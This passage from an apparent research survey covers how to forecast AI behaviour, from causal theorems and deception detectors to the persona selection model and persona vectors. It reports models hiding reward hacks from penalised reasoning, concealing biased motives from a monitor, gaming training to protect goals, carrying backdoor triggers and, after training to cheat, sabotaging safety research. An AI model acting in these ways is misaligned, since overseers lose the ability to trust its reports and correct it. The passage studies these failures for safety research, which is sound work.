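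In training, treatment 1 has an expected utility of 0.6 and treatment 0 has 0.4, so an agent with either world model prefers treatment 1. Suppose a hospital then uses the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1. An agent with model A expects 0.8 from treatment 1 and 0.2 from treatment 0, so it keeps choosing treatment 1. An agent with model B expects 0.4 from treatment 1 and 0.8 from treatment 0, so it switches to treatment 0.

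The two models agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1 in training. They disagree about types 2, 3 and 5, because no patient of these types had a blood pressure of 1 in training. More patients from the same environment would not settle the disagreement.

Theorem 1 states when an observer can do better than this. Let c be the context, meaning whatever the agent observes before it decides. The data put a lower limit L on the expected utility of a decision d after the intervention do(z), and an upper limit H on that of an alternative d′:

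L(d) = E(Y | c, z; d) × P(c, z; d) / [P(c, z; d) + 1 − P(z; d)]

H(d′) = [E(Y | c, z; d′) × P(c, z; d′) + 1 − P(z; d′)] / [P(c, z; d′) + 1 − P(z; d′)]

A grounded agent is weakly predictable if and only if L(d) is greater than H(d′) for some pair of decisions d and d′, in which case the observer can rule out d′. The term 1 − P(z; d) is the share of training cases in which Z had some other value, so there is no evidence about what fixing Z at z would do in them. The lower limit is the value if all these cases would turn out as badly as possible, and the upper limit is the value if they would all turn out as well as possible.

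In the medical example there is no context, so both denominators equal 1. Under treatment 1, 40% of patients had a blood pressure of 1 and did well, so L(1) is 0.4. Under treatment 0, 20% did, and the 60% with lower blood pressure might all do well after the change, so H(0) is 0.8. The difference is −0.4, so the observer cannot rule out treatment 0. The opposite comparison gives 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8, so the observer cannot rule out treatment 1 either. The data still narrow the agent's preference for treatment 1, measured as a difference in expected utility, to between −0.4 and 0.8. Without them it could be between −1 and 1.

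With different data the observer could make a firm prediction. Suppose that 90% of training patients had a blood pressure of 1, and that the share of all patients who had it and did well was 80% under treatment 1 and 20% under treatment 0. Then L(1) is 0.8 and H(0) is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the agent will not choose treatment 0. When there is no context, the condition can hold only if P(z; d) and P(z; d′) add up to more than 1, which means that z must have occurred in over half of training cases, averaged across the two decisions. The guarantee is therefore available only for changes that make an already common situation universal.

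### How far the proof reaches

Bellot and colleagues show that other kinds of evidence would narrow the limits. An observer who has watched the agent in several environments, each with different variables fixed, can rule out more decisions. Knowing some of the causal structure, such as which variables share a hidden cause, also helps. But if the observer knows only that a variable's behaviour will change, and not how, no data can rule out any decision.

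The limits also widen if the agent is not ideal. If its beliefs about the training environment can be wrong by up to 0.1 in total variation (a measure of the distance between two distributions), the two differences in the medical example fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. An agent that doesn't distinguish between options of nearly equal utility is also harder to predict, because the observer can rule out an option only if the other is better by some margin.

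The most important assumption for a theory of values is that the observer knows the agent's utility. In the medical example, both agents want patients to do well and differ only in their beliefs. If the agent has instead learned its own notion of health, which counts a patient as healthy in at least 90% of the cases where the official measure does, the differences fall to −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two notions relate, they fall to −1, and the behavioural data impose no limit. So when an agent's values are as uncertain as its beliefs, its past behaviour restricts its future choices only if the observer assumes a connection between what it was rewarded for and what it favours.

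Another theorem concerns a motive directly. A decision is fair in the theorem's sense if the agent thinks it would have had the same expected utility for a person had that person belonged to another group. If the observed average utility for people in the original group is 0.6, the difference in expected utility can be anything from −0.6 to 0.4. The range always includes zero and has a width of 1. Behaviour alone can therefore never establish that the agent thinks its decisions are unfair in this sense, or that it thinks they are nearly fair.

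These results prove the claim about behaviour for agents that fit the assumptions, but they give less support to the claim about internals. Bellot and colleagues use the world model as a mathematical description that tracks behaviour, and make no claim about the AI's architecture. The proof does not show that a researcher would find model A or model B inside the network. In the medical case, researchers could simply test the AI on a few simulated patients whose blood pressure is fixed at 1. They would need internal evidence only if no such trial were possible, or if the AI might behave differently because it was in a trial.

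The theorem also covers every world model that fits the data, however contrived. Real networks come from similar training on similar text, so some of these world models may never occur. This would explain why Smolin and Wilder's formulas predicted decisions in domains absent from the fitting data, and why the average of other models was such a good forecast in Blandfort and Pawar's tests. A defender of the behavioural view can accept the theorem and rely on this similarity. But the evidence for the similarity comes from situations where several models have been tested, so it is weakest for untested situations, where the theorem matters most.

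### Reasoning that no longer matches conduct

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Training can make this text less informative about a model's motives, which it seems to reveal without any study of the model's activations. In a passage of its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), Google analysed a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking (cheating on tasks) also affected the written reasoning.

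During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but hacking did not decline. Features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention hacks less often.

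Anyone who trusted the model's reasoning would have concluded that hacking had fallen sharply. But Google discovered the mismatch by examining the solutions, which are also outputs. The run is therefore a reason to distrust a model's reasoning, which is one kind of behavioural evidence. It would have supported the mechanistic view more strongly if the hacks had left no trace in the model's work.

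Developers could lose evidence about motive in the same way. Suppose a model reasoned during training about how its actions would shape later versions of itself, and chose actions to protect its current goals. Those actions would be poor evidence of what the model would do after training. The approval-seeking model posed the same problem, because the tests could not distinguish the cause of its good conduct from a preference for good conduct. If the model wrote this reasoning down, a developer could read the motive there. Google's run suggests that penalising such reasoning could remove the evidence without removing the motive.

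### Why testing may never be enough

Sharkey and colleagues call forecasting novel behaviour without using a model's internals "arguably impossible" because any set of tests is finite. Backdoors are the clearest example of behaviour that tests can miss. Researchers have trained models that behave badly only when a particular phrase appears in the prompt. If the phrase can be any sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10¹⁵ possibilities, and a tester with no information about the phrase will almost certainly not find it.

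Supporters of mechanistic grounding hope that researchers will eventually list a network's mechanisms and show that none would make it misbehave deliberately. A more modest goal is to check that a network has no components related to biological weapons and infer that it cannot help anyone build such weapons. Either conclusion requires a complete list, and current methods, including sparse autoencoders, leave much of the network's computation unexplained. The closest thing to a proof so far concerns the accuracy of a single-layer network on an artificial task, and even that took great effort.

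"Impossible" is too strong for ordinary forecasts, since behavioural methods have predicted responses to new kinds of question. The claim is more plausible for guarantees, where a single missed trigger matters. Even then, the argument shows only that behavioural tests are insufficient. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledged in January 2025 that interpretability methods did not outperform methods that treat the network as a black box, and later experiments have compared the two on unseen data. Sharkey and colleagues also define understanding a network partly as being able to predict its behaviour from knowledge of its mechanisms, so by their definition a mechanistic theory, like a behavioural one, has to predict behaviour.

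### Telling one goal from another

Even researchers with full access to a network may not know which goal to attribute to it. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that behavioural and mechanistic methods share this problem, and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

The demarcation problem is the difficulty of telling which of several similar goals an agent has. A tennis player may want to win a match, to win it by some margin, or to win it within a certain time. If a goal is a list of conditions, adding a condition gives a different goal, and much behaviour fits both. A mouse that runs to the cheese in a maze may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Examining internal mechanisms does not obviously help, because if every cheese-seeking mouse used to fit a probe was also hungry, the probe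 may detect hunger rather than cheese-seeking.

Rajcic and Søgaard add two difficulties specific to mechanistic methods. Different networks, or different parts of one network, can pursue the same goal through entirely different computations, so a probe that works in one place may fail in another. A goal may also depend partly on the world outside the network. For example, a mouse might respond only to yellow things, yet count as seeking cheese because the yellow things in its surroundings are cheese.

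Rajcic and Søgaard also infer from an experiment that goals are not directly encoded in a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and then trained other classifiers to identify each network's task from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). These classifiers did no better than chance. The inference goes well beyond this result, because many different sets of weights can compute the same function, and the probes that interpretability researchers use read activations, not raw weights.

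The best reply to the demarcation problem is that researchers can do more than read a network. They can intervene on it, and two computations that give the same output for every input may respond differently to an intervention. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use this to define what it takes for a network to carry out a particular algorithm. The basic condition is

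τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network, and ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. The function τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's. In other words, changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same answer as making the matching change to the algorithm and running that.

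Their example is a task with two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. A natural algorithm first works out whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Given the pairs (a, a) and (b, c), a network should answer "no". Researchers can then replace whatever seems to represent the second pair's result with its value from a run in which that pair was (d, d). If the network uses the algorithm, its answer should change to "yes", even though the input still contains b and c. A network that reached its answers without working out the second pair's result would have no such representation to replace.

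Geiger and colleagues report that a trained network passed this kind of test. Researchers could not match the intermediate results to groups of individual neurons, but they could after rotating the space of activations to look along new directions.

An intervention on the mouse could establish that its movements depend on an internal signal for yellow. We could then predict that the mouse will run towards a yellow sponge, whatever we call its goal. We can make this prediction even though goals depend on the environment, but that dependence is a reason to describe the mechanism and the environment separately. The remaining differences between descriptions matter only if they lead to different predictions. If wanting to win and wanting to win by two points would produce the same actions in every situation and under every intervention, a predictive theory doesn't have to choose between them.

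On this reply, whether a network counts as using an algorithm depends on which translations the researcher allows. With few restrictions, the claim that it uses one becomes trivial, an objection that the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised against early theories of computation. Most research on language models allows only linear translations, which is a reasonable convention, but Geiger and colleagues cite small networks whose representations are not linear. It also helps to know which algorithm to look for, and while there is an obvious one for comparing two pairs of objects, nobody has written one down for honesty.

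Rajcic and Søgaard would rather observe how agents behave in realistic simulations than attribute goals to them. They concede that such simulations must anticipate how people will use models in future, so this approach still faces the problem of situations nobody has thought to test. They also accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful in practice, which is all a forecaster needs.

### Where the labels come from

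Any probe for a motive depends on examples in which researchers already know the motive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers mostly lack such examples for deception. They focus on strategic deception, in which a model tries to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. To label a response as strategically deceptive, a researcher has to know what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve. To find this out, the researcher has to see how the model behaves when the circumstances change.

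Smith and colleagues give the example of a model that summarises loan applications for another copy of itself, which decides whether to approve them. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups in more critical language. It may have worked out how to conceal its reasons from the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of writing harsher summaries for some applicants, and the summaries would look the same either way. They compare this with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, then plays in the garden. If the dog keeps whining when its owner clearly doesn't believe it, it has probably learned a trick without any idea of what the owner thinks.

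Role-play also makes labels uncertain. The MASK test of lying under pressure includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent who must reassure the President after a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but surrounded it with descriptions of the agent's posture and expression, as if it were writing a story. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see MASK prompts in real use. All except Gemma rated most groups of these prompts as much less plausible than a set of genuine ones.

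A prompt can also change what a model appears to believe. After being told that it was Alibaba's Qwen, Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen under ordinary questioning. But after most MASK prompts, it identified itself correctly when asked to stop role-playing. A researcher who labelled both kinds of false statement as lies would be training a probe on two different things.

Smith and colleagues define belief much as Dennett does, by whether attributing it predicts behaviour. On this view, researchers can often infer an agent's beliefs, desires or actions if they know the other two. Biologists can guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety, and infer its beliefs from what it does. With a language model, researchers are uncertain about both beliefs and desires. If the model only converses, they also have few actions to compare with its statements.

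If this is right, internal evidence cannot replace the interpretation of behaviour, because that interpretation supplies the labels. A defender of the mechanistic view can reply that an instrument often becomes more reliable than the judgements used to calibrate it. The first thermometers had to agree with people's sense of hot and cold in obvious cases, and people later trusted them over their own senses in doubtful ones. Similarly, researchers might establish a model's motive in each of a few hundred cases by varying its circumstances many times. They could then fit a probe to those cases and apply it to a decision that nobody can repeat.

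Smith and colleagues object that, without clear cases of strategic deception, nobody can check whether a detector has generalised like this, though they do not deny that it might. Written reasoning provides some cases, since today's models usually state a complicated plan in words, but a probe trained on them may learn to detect the wording rather than the deception. Agents that take real actions may provide better cases, because their actions can contradict their statements. Clear cases are hardest to find for a model capable enough to behave exactly like an honest one whenever anyone is checking. A behavioural theory is least useful for such a model and internal evidence would be most valuable, but researchers have no clear cases to calibrate a probe against.

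The reply also assumes that the cases have something in common inside the network. Smith and colleagues show how this assumption could be false by imagining a model that is just an enormous table of stored answers. Some of the answers might count as strategic lies, but no pattern in the table would distinguish them from the rest. A more realistic example is a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks, although the program may have no component for them and may find each one separately by searching through possible moves. If a model's honesty were like this, a theory would have to describe it as a trait of the whole system, and measurements of particular components could provide only supporting evidence.

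## The persona selection model, a theory stated in terms of character

If honesty is a trait of a whole system, we can describe it as part of a character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out a theory of this kind in *The Persona Selection Model*. All three work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

Marks and colleagues start from the observation that a network can't predict text well without predicting what the people in it will say and do. The next line of a speech by Barack Obama depends on what Obama thinks, and the next sentence of a story depends on what its characters want. A model therefore learns to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems, during pre-training, when it learns to continue a very large body of text. A model that has had only this training is a base model. In post-training, developers train it further on dialogues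 between a user and an assistant. According to the theory, this selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the model behaves.

Marks and colleagues do not claim that these ideas are original. They credit Andreas (2022), Hubinger and colleagues (2023), Shanahan and colleagues (2023), Byrnes (2024), and the pseudonymous writers janus (2022) and nostalgebraist (2025).

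On this view, values belong to the character. Marks and colleagues are wary of attributing values to a network but think it reasonable to discuss the Assistant's values. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary for general readers, compares this to discussing Hamlet's psychology. An observer predicts the response to a new prompt by asking what the Assistant would do. To predict the effect of new training, the observer asks what sort of character would produce the training outputs and expects the Assistant to become more like that character. For example, a model trained to use archaic bird names also began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and claimed that the United States has 38 states.

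### Training examples as evidence about a character

Marks and colleagues describe post-training as an update to a probability distribution over personas. The arithmetic follows from Bayes' rule. Let P(k) be the probability, before a training example, that the Assistant is persona k. If the example pairs an input x with an output y, the new probability is

P(k | x, y) = P(y | x, k) × P(k) / Σⱼ [P(y | x, j) × P(j)]

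where P(y | x, k) is the probability that persona k would respond to x with y, and the sum runs over all the personas. A persona becomes more probable if it predicts the output better than the others do on average.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only two personas. The malicious one has a prior probability of 0.05 and responds to an ordinary coding request with insecure code half the time. The careful one has a prior of 0.95 and does so 1% of the time. After one example of insecure code, the probability of the malicious persona is

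0.05 × 0.5 / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.025 / 0.0345 ≈ 0.72

A malicious character would also give harmful advice about medicine or marriage, so the model becomes more likely to give such advice, even though the example contained only code. If the user had instead asked for insecure code and both personas complied equally often, the two likelihoods would cancel and the probability would stay at 0.05. The theory thus explains why the educational version of the data did not make models broadly misaligned on the standard questions.

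The two-persona example leaves out programmers who mean well but know little about security, who are probably the most common source of insecure code. Suppose this careless persona has a prior of 0.20, leaving 0.75 for the careful one, and writes insecure code 30% of the time. After one example, the careless persona has a probability of 0.65 and the malicious one 0.27. After three, the malicious persona is the most probable, at 0.54. But if the careless persona wrote insecure code 60% of the time, it would remain more probable than the malicious one after any number of examples. The forecast therefore depends on how well each persona explains the particular flaws in the data. The flaws in the emergent-misalignment data do favour malice, because the assistant often adds a serious vulnerability for no apparent reason while filling in a few missing lines. Still, someone who had expected the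 model to become merely careless could have used the same theory to defend that forecast.

The formula is also a poor guide to the size of an effect, though it can predict the direction given a good guess about the characters. In the two-persona example, each unrequested piece of insecure code multiplies the odds of malice by 50, so a second example would raise the probability to 0.99. Betley and colleagues used 6,000 examples, yet only 6% of GPT-4o's answers to the preregistered questions were misaligned. These figures are compatible, because a malicious character might answer most questions harmlessly, but the formula does not predict the rate. It also makes the success of the educational version look fragile. If a malicious persona were just 1% more likely than a careful one to comply with the request, 6,000 examples would multiply the odds of malice by about 10²⁶. Marks and colleagues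 themselves think it is somewhat too strong to claim that fine-tuning strictly amounts to conditioning on evidence.

Training gives the model a distribution over personas, and the prompt updates it further. Marks and colleagues use this to explain why a model may comply with a harmful request after a long prompt full of examples of the assistant complying. In their account, the examples are overwhelming evidence that this Assistant agrees to everything.

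### Inoculation prompting

The theory suggests a way to train on flawed data without the side effects. Inoculation prompting adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then omits it when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers all in Spanish and capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples, the finished model answered other questions in English, though still often in capitals. Wichers and colleagues, in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the technique to code written to cheat its tests, using training prompts that asked for hard-coded solutions.

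Anthropic reports a similar result for Claude. Training it to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination, but explicitly asking it to cheat during training prevented these other behaviours. Cheating on request is not evidence of a bad character, and Anthropic compares the difference to that between a child learning to bully and a child learning to play a bully in a school play.

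Tan and colleagues found that the meaning of the instruction matters. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets. An instruction that described the insecure code also worked, but a placebo with similar wording and no mention of flaws did not. In another experiment, they taught a small model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. "You are Alice", which named a character who writes in capitals, had a weaker effect.

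These results fit the persona explanation, but Tan and colleagues favour one that doesn't need a character. Training changes a network more when the desired output is unlikely. If an instruction already makes Spanish likely, the network can fit the data without acquiring a general tendency to speak Spanish. Both explanations imply that an effective instruction must describe the behaviour, so the placebo result doesn't help us choose between them.

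Behaviour that returns after inoculation is more informative. The persona account can accommodate some of it, because the prompt helps select the character. Dubiński and colleagues used data that led models to identify themselves as Hitler, and inoculated the models with an instruction to answer personal questions as a well-known person from the twentieth century might. Without a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation), none of the inoculated models claimed to be Hitler, and 2% of their answers were misaligned, compared with 11% for models without inoculation. When the researchers restored the instruction, 90% of responses identified the model as Hitler.

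Other cases are harder to explain by what a prompt implies about character. In a related experiment, the inoculation was an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Misalignment later rose significantly under the system prompt "Adopt a HHH LLM character", where HHH stands for helpful, honest and harmless. This prompt describes the opposite of a misaligned persona, but it shares the words "adopt" and "character" with the inoculation, so the model may have responded to the wording. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applied inoculation earlier in training, with an invented token in the instructions, and reported a similar result. Negating the instruction often still brought out misaligned behaviour, although the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs.

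Part of the benefit of inoculation may therefore come from teaching a model to misbehave only when a particular cue is present. *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* investigated this in seven experimental setups. Rephrasing the instruction during training made the model less dependent on one wording, but also made the unwanted traits more common. If the instruction worked only by making the behaviour acceptable, paraphrases should have worked just as well.

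A model's activations can help predict which prompts will bring the suppressed behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared a model's activations just before its response with those produced by the inoculation context. Prompts with more similar activations brought back more of the behaviour, and this similarity predicted the effect better than measures based only on the text, though a developer could also run the model on each prompt and count the misaligned answers. The result is consistent with the persona account, but it is equally consistent with the network having learned to recognise a cue.

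### What the theory needs from inside the network

Most of the theory's predictions are about how a model behaves before and after training, so they can be checked without recording activations. The bird names and emergent misalignment are examples. The theory also implies that stories about admirable AI systems should improve real ones. Tice and colleagues (2026), whom Marks and colleagues cite, found that adding descriptions of good or bad AI behaviour to the pre-training data shifted the finished assistant's behaviour in the same direction. Someone who holds the behavioural view could accept all of this and treat "persona" as shorthand for traits that tend to occur together in human writing.

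Questioning an assistant's base model is another way to test the theory from the outside. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) examines how much of the assistant's behaviour researchers can understand this way. In one case, a hidden instruction tells an assistant that it loves owls and should convey this in all its responses. Classifiers made by prompting missed intentions that the base models could detect. This result is easier to explain if the assistant still draws on what the base model learned.

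The claim that post-training mostly reuses existing characters is about the network itself. If it is true, the features that represent deception by people in a novel should also be active when the Assistant deceives someone, and developers could look for dangerous traits with probes fitted to ordinary text. The behavioural forecasts could be correct even if the claim were false, because training might build a new mechanism that happened to behave like a familiar character.

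Marks and colleagues report several examples of reuse. Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work on its post-trained version. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one feature is active both when the model faces an ethical dilemma and when it reads about characters who face one. The main attempts to find such character traits in activations, which produced persona vectors, the "assistant axis" and the "toxic persona" feature, also support the theory. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes identify emotional content as accurately in base models as in instruction-tuned ones, and presents this as further support. Equal accuracy shows that the information was present before instruction tuning, but not that the Assistant's conduct depends on it.

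Marks and colleagues also warn of a streetlight effect, named after the person who looks for lost keys under a lamp because the light is better there. Representations inherited from pre-training may be easier to interpret than those that post-training creates. Suppose that half of the representations behind an assistant's behaviour were new, and that researchers could interpret 40% of the inherited ones but only 5% of the new ones. Of the representations they understood, 89% would be inherited, compared with 50% of all those behind the behaviour. Minder and colleagues, whom Marks and colleagues cite, found that under 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model, but they could count only features that their method could detect. Such counts are therefore weak evidence that nothing important is new. A better test would measure how much of a behaviour remains when researchers remove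 every inherited feature they can identify.

### Awkward cases and possible refutations

AI assistants sometimes behave in ways that no human character would. They have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 and miscounted the letters in "strawberry". Marks and colleagues attribute such errors to the network's limited ability to simulate the Assistant. Similarly, a novelist who thinks water boils at 50°C will write characters who think so too, even if they are supposed to be scientists.

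Marks and colleagues explain self-contradiction similarly. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its reasoning, denied it in its answer, and then corrected itself. They suggest that the network had learned that the Assistant knows arithmetic and that it says "no" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, but failed to combine the two. Zou and colleagues (2023) used an optimisation procedure to find meaningless strings that make a model comply with harmful requests. These attacks are a harder case, because it is hard to see why such a string would be evidence about anyone's character. Marks and colleagues think that the strings corrupt the simulation, much as getting an author drunk might change how a character behaves.

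All these explanations are plausible, but Marks and colleagues developed them after the behaviour was known. If human-like behaviour supports the theory and other behaviour only shows that the simulation was poor, no output can count against the theory. The explanation of the nonsense strings also implies that a model's behaviour can depend on facts about the network that no description of the Assistant would include, which is important for forecasting.

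The theory does make some testable predictions. Suppose a developer wants a model to keep its system prompt secret. It could train the model either to deny having a system prompt or to say that it can't disclose the prompt. The denial is a lie, so Marks and colleagues expect training on it to produce an Assistant that is more willing to lie in general. A researcher could test this with behavioural data alone, by training one model each way and comparing how often they lie about other subjects. If a well-powered experiment found no difference, that would be evidence against the theory.

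It is also hard to decide in advance which character the data imply. *Inoculation Prompting* found that fine-tuning on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, also produced some broad misalignment. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model "perceives" malign intent in these answers. Most people would probably have guessed that the speaker was eccentric, and would not have forecast misalignment. Emergent misalignment also differs in some ways from the behaviour of a model told to play an evil character, so even the standard example may not involve the character that people first imagine. A fair test would have people infer a character from the training data before anyone trained a model. Researchers could then compare forecasts based on these judgements with those of simpler methods, such as Li and colleagues' measure of how far each test prompt lies from the training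 prompts.

### Whether the character is the only source of agency

Marks and colleagues leave open whether all of a model's agency belongs to the Assistant. They use "agency" to mean, roughly, having preferences about the future and choosing actions that bring about preferred outcomes. If something else in the network also pursued goals, even a perfect description of the Assistant would not be enough to account for the model's goals.

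On the "masked shoggoth" view, named after an alien monster from horror fiction, the network has goals of its own and plays the Assistant only while doing so serves those goals, so it could abandon the role in an unfamiliar situation. The opposite "operating system" view compares the network to a simulation engine that runs the Assistant as a computer runs a program. On this view, the engine has no goals, just as the laws of physics have none, and anyone who understands the Assistant can predict what it will do.

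There are also intermediate possibilities. Post-training might create a simple mechanism that switches between personas. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. If developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it might switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. The answer would be deceptive, but neither character would be lying, so a probe fitted to examples of lying characters could miss it. Another persona might play the Assistant as an actor would, distorting the performance for its own ends. Or the network might simulate a story in which the Assistant is helpful at first and later becomes corrupt without having planned to.

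Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect the Assistant to account for most of a model's agency. Post-training may mainly draw out abilities the network already has, and adapting an existing persona is probably a simpler way to fit the training data than building a new agent. The evidence for the first reason is mixed. They cite one study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

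### The coin-flip experiment

Marks and colleagues tested whether the Assistant's preferences affect text that the Assistant does not write. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user says a coin flip will decide which of two tasks to request. Heads means calculating the chance of rolling a total of seven with two dice, and tails means writing a program to plan the poisoning of a city's water supply. The message breaks off just before the user reports the result. The model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The preference for the harmless task appeared across 50 such prompts, half of which assigned that task to heads and half to tails. The base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

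We would not expect a pure predictor of what people write to favour either side, so the result counts against the strictest form of the operating system view. The other views can all explain it. The network may have acquired preferences that match the Assistant's, or it may predict that stories will turn out as the Assistant would like. On a looser operating system view, the Assistant's traits may carry over to other characters, including the user. Marks and colleagues conclude that results like this do little to settle which view is right.

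Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated the test with 400 prompts on open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Base models nearly always gave the two tasks close to equal probability. Most post-trained models gave the harmless task a higher probability, and this bias tended to grow with model size. The average probability of the harmless task was about 83% for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and about 54% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One model, Gemma 3 4B, had a slight bias in the opposite direction, which Nguyen could not explain.

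OLMo's developers publish versions of this open model from each stage of training, so Nguyen could find out when the bias arises. In the version trained for conversation, it appeared when the model learned from pairs of answers, one marked as better. A version trained for reasoning went through the same stages without acquiring the bias, probably because its pairs ranked the quality of reasoning instead of an assistant's conduct in conversation.

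Within each of six models, the bias also tended to be larger for pairs of tasks where the Assistant showed a stronger preference when asked directly (pooled correlation 0.46). Fine-tuning on bad advice about finance or extreme sports reversed the bias in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The users in that data made only ordinary requests, so the model probably didn't learn the new bias from information about users. Knowing the Assistant's preferences helps to predict text in someone else's voice, which is a success for the theory, although nobody yet knows how those preferences affect that text.

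Nguyen traced the bias to the later layers of the network, but this doesn't show whether the character's traits are leaking into the user's words or the network has acquired preferences of its own. Nguyen proposes training models to play several distinct characters and checking whether the bias changes with the character.

A similar bias appears when the Assistant itself is speaking. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models to choose between activities at random and found that they favoured the ones they preferred while presenting the choice as random. When the models could consult a clock, they often saw the time before deciding how it would determine the choice. The correlation between preference and choice was 0.53 with the clock but only 0.14 with a tool that flipped a fair coin, perhaps because heads naturally stands for the first option. The bias might partly reflect what the models judged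 best for the user, but an observer who knew the character's tastes could have predicted it.

The Assistant may become a less reliable guide to a model's behaviour as post-training grows. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the theory as roughly true of current models but argues that it will fail for superintelligent ones. Pre-training text contains no real examples of a superintelligence, so training would have to extend the Assistant beyond any character the network has learned. Long reasoning could weaken the link between persona and behaviour sooner. A model that generates many answers and picks the best one still relies on its persona to suggest and judge them, but reinforcement learning also shapes the search itself, and may do so in ways that no human character would explain. Marks and colleagues report that the theory did not seem to become less reliable during 2025,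 when developers greatly increased post-training, but they base this on their impression from working with the models and give no measurement.

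## Persona vectors as a link between traits and activations

If a model plays a character, some difference in its activations should correspond to each of the character's traits. A persona vector is a direction that represents this difference for one trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a philosophical paper about which parts of a language model might count as minds, reports that Chen's team found such directions in two small open models for seven traits: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour.

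Later papers attribute three claims to this work. The first is that projecting activations onto the vector measures how strongly a model shows the trait, and the second is that adding the vector makes the model show it more. The third is that movement along the vector tracks how fine-tuning changes a model's character, and *Concept Influence* (2026) credits the method with identifying fine-tuning data that will give a model a particular trait. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the third, about fine-tuning, is the most important for forecasting.

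### From prompts to a direction

The method starts from a short description of a trait. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) follows the original procedure, in which a large model turns the description into five pairs of system prompts, forty questions and a scoring guide. Each pair has one prompt to bring out the trait and one to suppress it. The model under study answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt, and the other half are kept for testing. Another language model, the judge, uses the guide to score from 0 to 100 how strongly each answer shows the trait.

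Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the remaining steps. The researchers discard answers that are incoherent or do not show the intended character. For each remaining answer, they average the activations at one layer over all the tokens the model wrote. The persona vector is the difference between the averages for the two groups:

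v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

With v scaled to a direction d of length one, as in the earlier flattery example, researchers project a mean activation h̄ onto it, and to follow fine-tuning they compare the projections before and after:

s = h̄ · d  and  Δs = s(after) − s(before)

To steer, they add the direction to each activation as the model writes:

h ← h + c × μ × d

where μ is the average length of activations at that layer and c sets the strength.

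Suppose each activation is a list of three numbers, sycophantic answers average (2, 5, 1) and frank answers average (2, 1, 4). Then v is (0, 4, −3), its length is 5, and d is (0, 0.8, −0.6). If a model's mean activation on neutral prompts is (3, 2, 2) before fine-tuning and (3, 4, 1) after it, its projection onto d rises from 0.4 to 2.6. The frank average projects to −1.6 and the sycophantic average to 3.4, so fine-tuning has moved the model's projection from 40% to 84% of the way from the frank average to the sycophantic one. Steering the original model with c = 0.5 and μ = 4 would add (0, 1.6, −1.2) to its activations and raise its projection to 2.4.

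### Reading a trait and inducing it

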